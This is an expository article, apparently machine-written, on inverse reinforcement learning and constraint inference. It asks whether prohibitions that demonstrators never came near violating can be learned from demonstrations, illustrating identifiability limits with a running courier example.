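# Can prohibitions that demonstrators never came near violating be learned from demonstrations?

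## What it means to learn a prohibition from behaviour

In learning from demonstration, a learner, usually a computer program, watches someone perform a task well and works out how to perform it too. Engineers use these methods where showing good behaviour is easier than writing it down. Good behaviour depends partly on what people avoid doing. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen and doesn't need to be told not to break your plates. Researchers have therefore tried to infer from demonstrations what people refuse to do as well as what they pursue. But a refusal shows in behaviour only if the person had some reason to do the thing they refused. If no demonstrator was ever tempted to break a rule, their behaviour may look the same whether or not the rule exists.

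Suppose a courier carries a parcel every day from a depot to the same customer. The direct route crosses a private garden and takes 5 minutes, the street takes 7, and a route through a railway yard takes 15. The garden and the yard are both off limits, and the courier takes the street every day. Staying out of the garden adds two minutes to each trip, while staying out of the yard adds no time because the street is faster anyway.

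### The courier's problem in formal terms

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the depot, the garden gate, the corner by the yard), actions (go through the gate, turn left), the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent is assumed to pursue the largest total. If the courier cares only about time, each minute has a reward of −1, and the three routes total −5, −7 and −15. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state; the courier's policy is to take the street with probability 1. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A month of deliveries yields about twenty identical demonstrations.

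A prohibition, or constraint, is a set of states the demonstrator will not enter or actions the demonstrator will not take, whatever the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) represent a constraint as a set of state–action pairs and impose it by removing the prohibited actions from those available in each state. They also remove any action that leads with certainty to a state where no permitted action remains.

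The words "whatever the reward" separate a prohibition from a strong dislike. Suppose the courier is free to cross the garden but finds it as unpleasant as 2.5 extra minutes of walking. The garden route then counts as 7.5 minutes against the street's 7, so the courier takes the street, as it would under a ban. If roadworks slow the street to 8 minutes, a courier with the dislike cuts through the garden, while one under the ban still takes the street. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an example of this form to show that penalties and constraints carry over differently to new circumstances. In the survey's terms, a prohibition is a hard constraint, which permits no violation. A soft constraint only caps the expected amount of violation over time, as in "no more than one garden crossing a month, on average".

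The model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts a prohibition with a disposition that an agent learns from experience. An agent with a learned disposition breaks the rule less often as it gains experience, but the probability never reaches zero, and later experience can reverse the habit. A prohibition is the limiting case, a disposition so firm from the outset that no experience can change it. An agent with a prohibition never breaks the rule and can never learn that the rule was wrong.

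A prohibition is binding if it changed what the demonstrator did, because the demonstrator would have done better by breaking it. It is slack if removing it would have left the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. The garden ban is binding because the courier would change route if the garden were opened to the public. The yard ban is slack, since the courier would still take the street even if the yard were open.

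Both words come from optimisation theory, where their use is a little narrower. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write a constraint as a function $c$ that must not exceed zero and attach to it a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, which is roughly the reward the demonstrator would gain from a slight loosening of the rule. At an optimum the two satisfy

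$$\lambda\, c = 0,$$

a condition that mathematicians call complementary slackness. If the demonstrator stays strictly inside the limit, the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the demonstrator is exactly at the limit, like a hurried van driver doing 30 km/h where the limit is 30. This test concerns small changes, however, and a courier on the street is not pressed up against the garden hedge. For a choice between separate routes the comparison has to be larger: delete the rule, let the demonstrator choose afresh, and see whether the choice moves.

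A rule is therefore slack only relative to a situation. If a burst water main closes the street one morning, the yard ban also binds, because without it the courier would cut through the yard instead of taking a longer, permitted detour. Physical distance matters little, since the courier may walk along the yard fence every day and still have no reason to climb it. For the purposes of learning, a demonstrator "never came near" violating a rule if breaking it was never close to being the better option.

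So far the courier has made no mistakes. Much of the literature on constraint inference allows for some by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant, $\beta$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

Here $R(i)$ is the total reward of route $i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted routes. A forbidden route has probability zero. The constant $\beta$ measures how closely the chooser follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$, all permitted routes are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best permitted route approaches 1. For values in between, each minute saved multiplies a route's odds by $e^{\beta}$. Scobee and Sastry apply the formula to whole trajectories.

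A prohibition removes a term from the sum in the formula's denominator. The garden ban removes the largest term, while the yard ban removes a very small one. The larger the missing term, the more evidence an absence provides. No ban is perfectly slack for a chooser of this kind, because the courier would have wandered through an open yard on some extremely rare morning.

### What different learners take in and give out

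Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem for MDPs as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Scobee and Sastry trace an earlier version to Kalman's work on control systems in 1964. Given the courier's deliveries, an IRL program might return a small penalty for each minute and a large penalty for standing in the garden. The output has no separate place for a rule, so whatever keeps the courier out of the garden has to appear as a number attached to the garden or to the street.

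Constraint inference usually takes the demonstrations and the whole MDP, including the reward function, and returns a set of forbidden states or actions. It is also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, inverse constraint learning or constrained inverse optimal control, depending on the mathematical tools. Liu and colleagues describe a loop that many of these methods share. The program first computes the best policy with no prohibitions, which goes through the garden. The courier did not go that way, so the program marks the garden as forbidden and computes again. The best policy now takes the street, which matches the demonstrations, so the loop stops. It never marks the yard as forbidden, because neither policy went through it. Kim and colleagues describe the aim as inferring constraints that rule out high-reward options the expert could have taken but didn't.

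This inference relies heavily on knowing the reward. A program that did not know the courier was in a hurry could attribute the missing garden crossings to taste. Some methods relax this assumption. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer individual preferences and shared prohibitions together, reasoning that some drivers like speed and others scenery, but the same speed limits apply to all. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that the reward is known, but not that the learner knows how actions change the state. They also require that no demonstration break the rule, which excludes the easiest source of information about where the rule lies.

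Imitation learning produces a policy from demonstrations, without rewards. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model for the policy, choose a measure of error, and adjust the model until the error is small. The model learns to map situations to actions as the courier did, but nothing in the procedure represents the courier's reasons. At the depot, it will choose the street. At a corner where the courier never stood, its output depends on how it happens to generalise beyond the data. Usage of the term "imitation learning" varies, and the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) counts IRL as a form of it. The narrower meaning, copying without inferring reasons, is the useful one for questions about rules because it distinguishes learners that represent a reason for the courier's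 route from those that do not.

### Why an act may be missing from the record

In a month of deliveries, the courier never goes through the garden or the yard. The courier also never travels by helicopter, never takes the canal towpath, which is legal and takes 20 minutes, and never cuts through a shopping arcade, which would take 6 minutes but has a back door the courier has never noticed. The delivery record doesn't distinguish between these five absences.

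The garden is attractive but forbidden. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state formally that if an action the expert did not take would have earned more reward than what the expert did, it must break some rule, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. The argument assumes that the expert maximises reward within the rules and has every option in view. The expert did not have the arcade in view, so the same reasoning would wrongly classify it as forbidden.

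The courier would avoid both the yard and the towpath just to save time, though only the yard is forbidden. Comparing rewards therefore cannot distinguish them. A learner that treats every unvisited place as suspect will be right about the yard but wrong about the towpath. Shah and colleagues met this problem in a simulated grid where water tiles were off limits. Their program correctly marked water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles because neither of the simulated travellers had any reason to step on them.

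Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general driving model that might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because of its engine. They count both limits as constraints, calling higher speeds "prohibited" and higher accelerations "infeasible". The distinction doesn't affect predictions about that car on that road, but it matters if someone fits a larger engine, because the driver will then use the extra acceleration but should still observe the speed limit.

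The courier may simply never have thought of the arcade. Economists have studied this possibility closely because it undermines the usual inference from choices to preferences. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) give the example of someone who picks the best item on the first page of search results while a better one sits on the second. They point out that choices reveal no preference without some assumption about attention, since one can always claim that the person ignored everything else. They therefore assume that removing an ignored option doesn't change which other options the person considers. If removing an unchosen option does change the choice, the person must have considered that option. But an observer has to see choices from more than one menu to apply this test, and the courier's menu is the same every day.

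Forbidden acts and unconsidered acts are also harder to tell apart in people than in a diagram. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are those that are both likely and generally valuable. An immoral act may therefore never be weighed. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), an account of earlier work by Phillips and Cushman, gives the example of a candy bar on a co-worker's desk. Many people's immediate response may be that taking it is not possible. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, an essay in animal ethics, describes some vegans to whom animal products do not occur as an option when they choose what to eat, which is different from considering the cheese and turning it down. In such people the rule may operate by keeping the act out of mind, so an act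 can be both unconsidered and forbidden. Similarly, a courier who has never considered the yard may have ruled it out on grounds of time, or may have absorbed as a child that one does not walk on railways.

### What counts as having learned the rule

In the most demanding sense, learning a prohibition means recovering the rule well enough to mark the garden and yard as forbidden on a map and leave everything else clear. A learner that marks the whole town except the street has not recovered the rule, although it will never trespass. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which a rule is already broken from the wider set of states from which breaking it is inevitable. For example, a courier on a bicycle with bad brakes who starts down a steep lane that ends at an open garden gate will finish in the garden.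 A careful courier therefore avoids the lane too, just as if the lane itself were forbidden. The paper argues that constraint inference recovers the wider set, which would change if the brakes were repaired, even though the rule about the garden would stay the same.

A learner may instead keep the rule only on the tasks shown. A delivery robot that copies the courier's route stays out of the garden and the yard every day, but it need not represent either. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed for something similar with rewards. Their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for many purposes, but we can infer little from it about how the learner will behave when the task changes.

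The remaining sense is that the learner keeps the rule on new tasks, for instance when the street is closed or a customer moves to the far side of the railway. Copying a demonstrated route is not enough here. Hugessen and colleagues note in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that imitation learning extends to a new task only if experts demonstrate that task too. A learner that had recovered the rule could plan new routes that obey it. Full recovery is sufficient for this but not necessary, since a learner can be wrong about the yard without consequence if its future tasks never make the yard worth entering. An overly cautious learner also keeps the rule, but it fails to deliver some parcels that could have gone by a permitted route, so a fair test on new tasks has to count needless refusals as well as violations.

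Published studies differ on whether they try to recover the exact prohibition. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems", because the data give no way to distinguish two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits. They aim instead to match the expert's safety and to stay safe on average over new tasks drawn from the same source as the old ones. Other researchers do try to recover the constraint itself. According to a count by Yue and colleagues, most work on inferring constraints has tested them only in the environment where the program learned them. A rule that did not restrict behaviour during the demonstrations is unlikely to restrict it in such a test.

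## What unlimited observation of behaviour leaves undetermined about values

A month of deliveries may be too small a sample to show whether the yard is off limits. Theorists study what a longer record could show by assuming that the learner has the best data observation could provide. The learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, including the probability of every action in every state, and knows how the world responds to each action. The reward is identifiable if only one reward function fits such data. Proofs about identifiability also apply to rules, because inverse reinforcement learning can record a rule only as a number in the reward function. These proofs establish which numbers for the yard are compatible with a perfectly known policy.

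### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Under that reward, no route is better than any other, so daily trespassing by the courier would fit it as well as taking the street does.

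Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. In a single choice between routes, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, this rule gives the street 1 and every other route −1, so the yard gets the same reward as the legal towpath. That result comes from the selection rule, since the deliveries also fit many other rewards.

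A less obvious ambiguity arises when rewards arrive over time. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that a change of the following form never alters which policies are optimal:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. The change is called potential shaping.

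Suppose a courier's world has two states, the depot and the customer's door, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In each state the courier can stay or walk to the other. Walking from the depot to the customer's door gives a reward of 10, and every other action gives 0. We choose a potential of 0 for the depot and 10 for the customer's door.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 10 | 19 |
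| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | −10 |
| Stay at customer | 0 | −1 |

A round trip from the depot is worth 10 in the original column and 19 + 0.9 × (−10) = 10 in the shaped one. Over an endless run of moves, every plan that starts at the depot keeps its total and every plan that starts at the customer's door loses 10, so the ranking of plans from each starting point stays the same. Yet someone who saw only the shaped column might think the courier strongly objects to leaving customers. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some environment.

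### What mistakes reveal

A demonstrator who never errs reveals only which option ranks first. One who errs reveals more, because costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their demonstrator maximises total reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for such a demonstrator is a version of the Boltzmann formula, in which the probability of an action depends on its immediate reward and on the value of the state it leads to. If $1/\beta$ is the weight on the entropy bonus, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

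$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

$T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $v$ is any function of the state. The terms containing $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the possible next states. So, up to shaping, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, divided by $\beta$.

Cao and colleagues explain the remaining freedom by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state. In the two-state world, the policy fixes only two of the reward's four degrees of freedom. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later works within this limit and gives guarantees for reconstructing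 one representative of the class, which it selects by least squares.

For a single choice of route, shaping adds the same constant to every option, so the log-probabilities determine the differences in reward exactly. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 per minute and the yard is open. The yard is 8 minutes slower than the street, so the courier takes it about once for every 3,000 mornings on the street, since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$. An observer who knew that frequency could take its logarithm and recover the 8 minutes. If the courier also had a distaste for railways equivalent to another 5 minutes, the frequency would fall to about one in 440,000, and the observer could recover that too.

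A prohibited action has a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite, so the theorem assumes that every action has positive probability in every state. It covers a courier who dislikes the yard, however intensely, but not one who would never enter it. An unlimited record still helps if the observer knows that the courier errs in this way. A courier who sometimes blunders onto the 20-minute towpath but never into the 15-minute yard must be avoiding the yard for some reason other than time. This inference assumes that the demonstrator eventually makes every available mistake, including absurd ones.

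### Actions that never occur

Many models of imperfect choice do not have that property. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover a wide range of them with one theorem. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The demonstrator maximises reward minus some convex penalty $f(\mu)$, while keeping the average of certain known costs below fixed limits. Setting $f$ to minus the entropy gives the demonstrator of Cao and colleagues, and setting it to zero gives one who never errs. Under a mild technical condition, the behaviour $\mu$ is optimal for a reward $r$ if and only if

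$$r \in \partial f(\mu) + \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{C}(\mu) + \mathcal{E}(\mu).$$

The term $\partial f(\mu)$ is the slope of the penalty at the observed behaviour. For entropy, it supplies the logarithm of the policy. $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the shaping changes. $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$ allows any amount of extra reward for costly actions when the demonstrator is exactly at one of the known limits.

Slack prohibitions depend on the last term, $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$, which contains every reduction, however large, in the rewards of actions that the demonstrator never takes. Any reward that fits the behaviour still fits after a million is subtracted from its value for an untaken action.

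An example from the paper compares a demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse action with one who never does. Both choose between action A, with reward 0, and action B, with reward 2, in a single state. The first demonstrator has an entropy bonus of weight 1 and chooses A with probability 0.12 and B with probability 0.88. Before rounding, the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's is 2, so the observer recovers the gap between the rewards. The second demonstrator has, instead of the entropy bonus, a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, which also favours spreading choices out, but only weakly. This demonstrator always chooses B, because shifting a small probability $\varepsilon$ to A would lose $2\varepsilon$ in reward and save only about $\varepsilon$ in penalty. Any gap of 1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so with B's reward fixed at 2, A's could be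 1, 0 or −1,000,000.

The same problem arises with the courier who never errs. The street is worth −7, and the yard can have any value below that. A value of −15 means the yard is merely slow, −1,000 means the courier detests it, and minus infinity means it is prohibited. The courier makes the same deliveries in every case, however long we watch.

Known rules that do bind create a different ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to actions A and B, restore the entropy bonus and add a known rule that the demonstrator may choose B at most three-quarters of the time. The demonstrator chooses B exactly that often. The true gap between the rewards is 2, but a learner that ignored the rule would infer a gap of about 1.1, and one that knows the rule can infer only that the gap is at least that large.

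Some engineers might prefer to replace explicit rules with penalties in the reward. For strictly convex $f$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this reproduces the behaviour: the demonstrator acts as if it had no limits but were penalised for each cost. By complementary slackness, the penalty weight for a slack limit is zero, so that limit does not appear in the combined reward.

### When the ambiguity matters

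A learner may not need the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let $f$ now stand for the function that turns a reward into the data the learner would see, and $g$ for the function that turns a reward into whatever the user wants to know. The data are sufficient if, for all rewards,

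$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \implies g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Rewards that produce the same data form an invariance class, and ambiguity within a class is harmless if every member implies the same answer to the user's question. If $R_1$ assigns the yard −15 and $R_2$ assigns it −1,000, a faultless courier takes the street on an ordinary morning under either reward, so the data are enough to predict ordinary mornings. When the street is closed, the courier goes through the yard under $R_1$ and along the towpath under $R_2$. The learner can't predict which route the courier will take from ordinary mornings, however many it has seen.

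Skalse and colleagues worked out the invariance classes for many kinds of data. Demonstrations by an optimal agent are among the most ambiguous. They leave the reward in states the agent never visits almost unconstrained, as long as it doesn't make going there better than what the agent did. The reward in the yard could be very high if the penalty for climbing the fence were large enough to keep the courier out. By contrast, if a person compares short stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann-distributed errors, an unlimited set of comparisons determines the reward of everything that can physically happen. These comparisons can include acts the person would never perform.

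Even the milder ambiguities can lead to wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider the favourable case where the demonstrator takes every action sometimes, so that no reward can fall without limit. They show that the rewards that fit the demonstrations must all equal the true one, up to an added constant, if each is to give the right behaviour under every small change in how actions work and every setting of the known limits. If the reward can take any form and there is more than one state, demonstrations from a single environment never narrow the rewards this far.

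The depot example shows how shaping can do damage. Suppose the learner stores the shaped rewards by state and action, and the path back from the customer deteriorates until only one attempt in four succeeds. Failed attempts carry no penalty under the original rewards, so the courier keeps trying. Under the shaped rewards, each attempt carries a penalty of 10, so the learner's best plan is to deliver one parcel and then stay at the customer's door for ever.

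Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition for this that engineers can check when they know the environment. The reward must depend on a limited set of features whose effects neither shaping nor the known costs can reproduce. For example, if we assume the courier cares only about minutes, the learner has to estimate a single number. But a reward based only on minutes cannot represent an aversion to the yard, so the assumption makes the reward identifiable by ruling out that aversion in advance.

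Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations determine even less when the reward depends on where an action ends up. Demonstrations then fix at most the average reward over the outcomes that occur. If stepping through the yard gate always leads onto the tracks, nothing in the demonstrations constrains the reward for stepping through the gate onto a footbridge. If the railway later built one, the learned reward for using it could be anything. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the dynamics differ at even one state, the invariance class contains rewards at distance 1 from each other. This is a worst case, and an algorithm with sensible built-in preferences may do much better, but its success would then depend partly on those preferences.

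Their paper also covers learners that have the wrong model of the demonstrator. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will still find the right optimal policies if the demonstrator errs in some other pattern, as long as every action has positive probability and the best actions are the most likely. It will still rank all policies correctly if it is wrong about $\beta$, but not if it is wrong about anything else. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in its model of the demonstrator. All of these learners also lose their guarantees if they are wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or about how actions change the state.

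Skalse and Abate expect that, in practice, most sensible algorithms will treat actions with probability zero as rare. The inferred penalty for a prohibited action then depends on how rare the programmer makes it. With $\beta$ at 1 per minute, a minimum probability of one in a thousand makes each unused route about 7 minutes worse than the street, because the logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. The garden, the yard and the towpath all come out at roughly 14 minutes. If the street closes, the program therefore ranks the towpath, the only legal route of the three, no higher than the other two. A minimum of one in a million would raise all three to about 21 minutes and leave them tied.

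### Watching in several environments

Observing behaviour in new circumstances can rule out rewards that endless observation in one circumstance cannot. In the depot example, a very impatient courier, with a discount factor of 0.3, would walk back for more parcels under the original rewards but stay at the customer's door under the shaped ones. Watching both this courier and the patient one therefore rules out the shaped rewards.

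Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward can be identified up to a constant from two entropy-regularised demonstrators who share it but differ in their discount factors or in the effects of their actions. Comparing the logarithms of their policies gives one equation for each state and action, with only two unknowns per state, the values that the two demonstrators assign to it. This works when the environments differ enough for the equations to determine these values. When the environments are almost alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

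Amin and Singh (2016) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for demonstrators who never err. A learner that observes them in suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) also studied identification from several experts. The proof of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's transfer theorem uses related logic. It finds two nearby environments such that only the true reward, up to an added constant, works in both.

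For prohibitions, the choice of environments matters more than their number, which is why some experiments on constraint inference vary the task. Even then, Cao and colleagues' theorem requires the demonstrators to take every action sometimes. With a courier who never errs, each new situation gives at most an upper bound on the value of the yard. If the street closes and the courier takes the 20-minute towpath instead of crossing the yard, the yard is worth at most −20. If the towpath also floods and the courier accepts a 40-minute detour, the bound drops to −40. However many such mornings we observe, we cannot distinguish a courier who would never enter the yard, whatever the reward, from one who would enter it to avoid a long enough detour. If the yard is never the quickest route, the bound stays at the level set by the courier's usual choice of the street.

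Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts on a person's behalf in one task after another. The person provides a demonstration only when the agent acts less well than the person would have, and the aim is to keep the number of such cases small. A delivery agent in this position would not have to wait for a demonstration on a morning when cutting through the yard saved time. It might cut through on the first such morning and learn of the person's objection from the demonstration that followed.

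### A ban, a blind spot or a locked gate

Suppose an unlimited record shows that the courier never uses the yard, even when it would save time. The yard may be prohibited, its gate may be locked, or the courier may not have noticed the gate. Each explanation removes the yard's term from the Boltzmann formula. The probabilities of the other routes are identical in all three cases, so more data on the same choices cannot tell them apart.

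Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and wants to pay more for fewer peanuts.

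Freedman and colleagues tested errors about which options the human had in simulated grids containing lava, where a robot inferred how much the demonstrator minded the lava and each step taken. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but some cases were very bad. The worst arose when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the human and also overlooked some of the human's real options. In a separate trial, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so never considered a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot took the human's walk through lava as a rejection of the safer path and badly misjudged what the human wanted. Freedman and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a robot can come to believe the opposite of the truth.

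One of their theorems applies directly to slack prohibitions. It concerns errors about the available options that would not have changed the person's choice, and a prohibition is slack when lifting it would not have changed that choice. If the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, the expected loss from these errors is zero in the environment where the person gave the demonstration. A robot that wrongly believes the yard is open may therefore lose nothing on average while the street stays open, but the theorem does not guarantee this once the street closes.

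The ambiguity is deeper if the learner does not know how competent the demonstrator is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. It proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever reward it received. The courier could therefore be a capable person who respects the garden ban, or someone who wants to trespass but whose faulty planning keeps them out every morning. Observing the courier in new environments does not help, because a planner can be wrong in those too.

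Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find that it favours the wrong candidates. One very short program combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and adds a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the true planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

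These results depend on the choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the correct description of a human being is much longer than the degenerate ones. Few people would take the theorem as a reason to doubt that couriers want to deliver parcels, but it shows that their confidence must come from something other than the deliveries. Armstrong and Mindermann call this other source normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

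Researchers have tried several ways to supply a model of the planner. Skalse and Abate describe models that build in known human habits, such as overvaluing the near future or avoiding risk. They cite work by Chan and colleagues (2021) showing that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data separately from the reward, which has proved difficult in practice. Better models of the planner would help distinguish a courier's mistakes from the courier's wishes, but they would help with the yard only if they also described well what couriers notice and are able to do.

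People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A neighbour who saw the courier walk past the yard every morning would probably say that couriers aren't allowed in there, but this would rest on general knowledge of railways, and the deliveries would add almost nothing to it. Asking the courier also requires assumptions. In this framework an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it informs only a listener who already assumes that the courier understands the question and answers honestly.

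## Which forbidden regions safe demonstrations can reveal

Much of the ambiguity described so far comes from not knowing what the demonstrator wants or how well they plan. Robotics researchers often remove both unknowns by assumption, so the learner has to infer only the rule. They give the learner the reward for every path and a model of which movements are physically possible, and they assume each demonstration is the highest-reward permitted way of doing its task.

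*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the fact that, under these assumptions, any better path that was physically open to the demonstrator must break the rule somewhere. For instance, the courier's 5-minute route enters the garden by a gate, crosses a lawn and leaves by a second gate. Since the courier takes the 7-minute street instead, at least one of those places must be off limits, though we can't tell which. The 15-minute route through the yard is slower than the street, so we learn nothing from the courier not taking it.

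The program divides the map into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be permitted, and every path better than a demonstrated one must contain at least one forbidden cell. There are usually many ways of labeling the cells that satisfy these conditions, so the program tests cells one at a time. It labels a cell as permitted and searches for labels for the other cells that satisfy the conditions. If there are none, the cell is certainly forbidden.

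Long declined paths carry little information. With $G$ cells there are $2^G$ possible maps. A declined path of $T$ cells whose ends are known to be permitted eliminates only the maps in which all $T-2$ cells in between are permitted. For a path of 12 cells, that is one map in 1,024. A declined path that differs from a demonstration in a single cell eliminates half of the maps, because that cell must be forbidden. The program therefore changes only short stretches of each demonstration.

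The demonstrator need not be perfect. If their cost may exceed the minimum by a factor of up to $1+\delta$, the program counts as unsafe only paths that cost less than the demonstration divided by $1+\delta$. This can discard much of the evidence. If the courier might take up to 50% longer than necessary, a 7-minute trip rules out only routes that take less than 4 minutes 40 seconds, so it no longer shows that the garden is forbidden.

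### Why only the edge is certain

Even with a perfect demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations, most of a large forbidden region stays uncertain. Suppose that time advances in steps and that nobody can move further than $\Delta x$ in one step. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the forbidden region, and let $\mathrm{sd}(x,\mathcal{A})$ be the distance from a point $x$ to the region's edge, counted as negative inside the region. Chou and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the set $\mathcal{A}_l$ of points a learner can be certain are forbidden satisfies

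$$\mathcal{A}_l \subseteq \{x \in \mathcal{A} : -\Delta x \le \mathrm{sd}(x,\mathcal{A}) \le 0\}.$$

In words, certainty reaches no deeper than one step's travel from the edge.

The proof starts from the fact that a declined path shows only that at least one of its points is forbidden. To identify a particular point as forbidden, the learner must establish that every other point on the path is permitted, which it can do only if demonstrations passed through them. The point just before the forbidden one is therefore permitted, so it lies outside the forbidden region. It is also at most one step away, so the forbidden point is within one step of the region's edge.

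Combining many declined paths does not overcome this limit. For any point deep inside the region, there is a map that permits that point but forbids every other place the demonstrators never visited. This map explains every declined path unless one of them has that point as its only unvisited place. No path does, because a path must cross other unvisited places to reach the deep interior.

Shorter steps make the strip thinner, and for continuous movement only the edge remains. If the garden measures 30 by 20 metres and the courier moves in steps of up to 1.5 metres, the strip covers 141 of the 600 square metres. Whatever the courier does, we can't rule out that the lawn is open to everyone and only the flower bed around it is forbidden.

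The two rules have the same effect on someone on foot. Once the flower bed is forbidden, nobody can walk to the lawn, so also banning the lawn would change no one's behaviour. The prohibition on the interior of a forbidden region is therefore slack, even when the region as a whole binds every day. The two rules would differ for a delivery drone, which could land on the lawn without touching the flowers.

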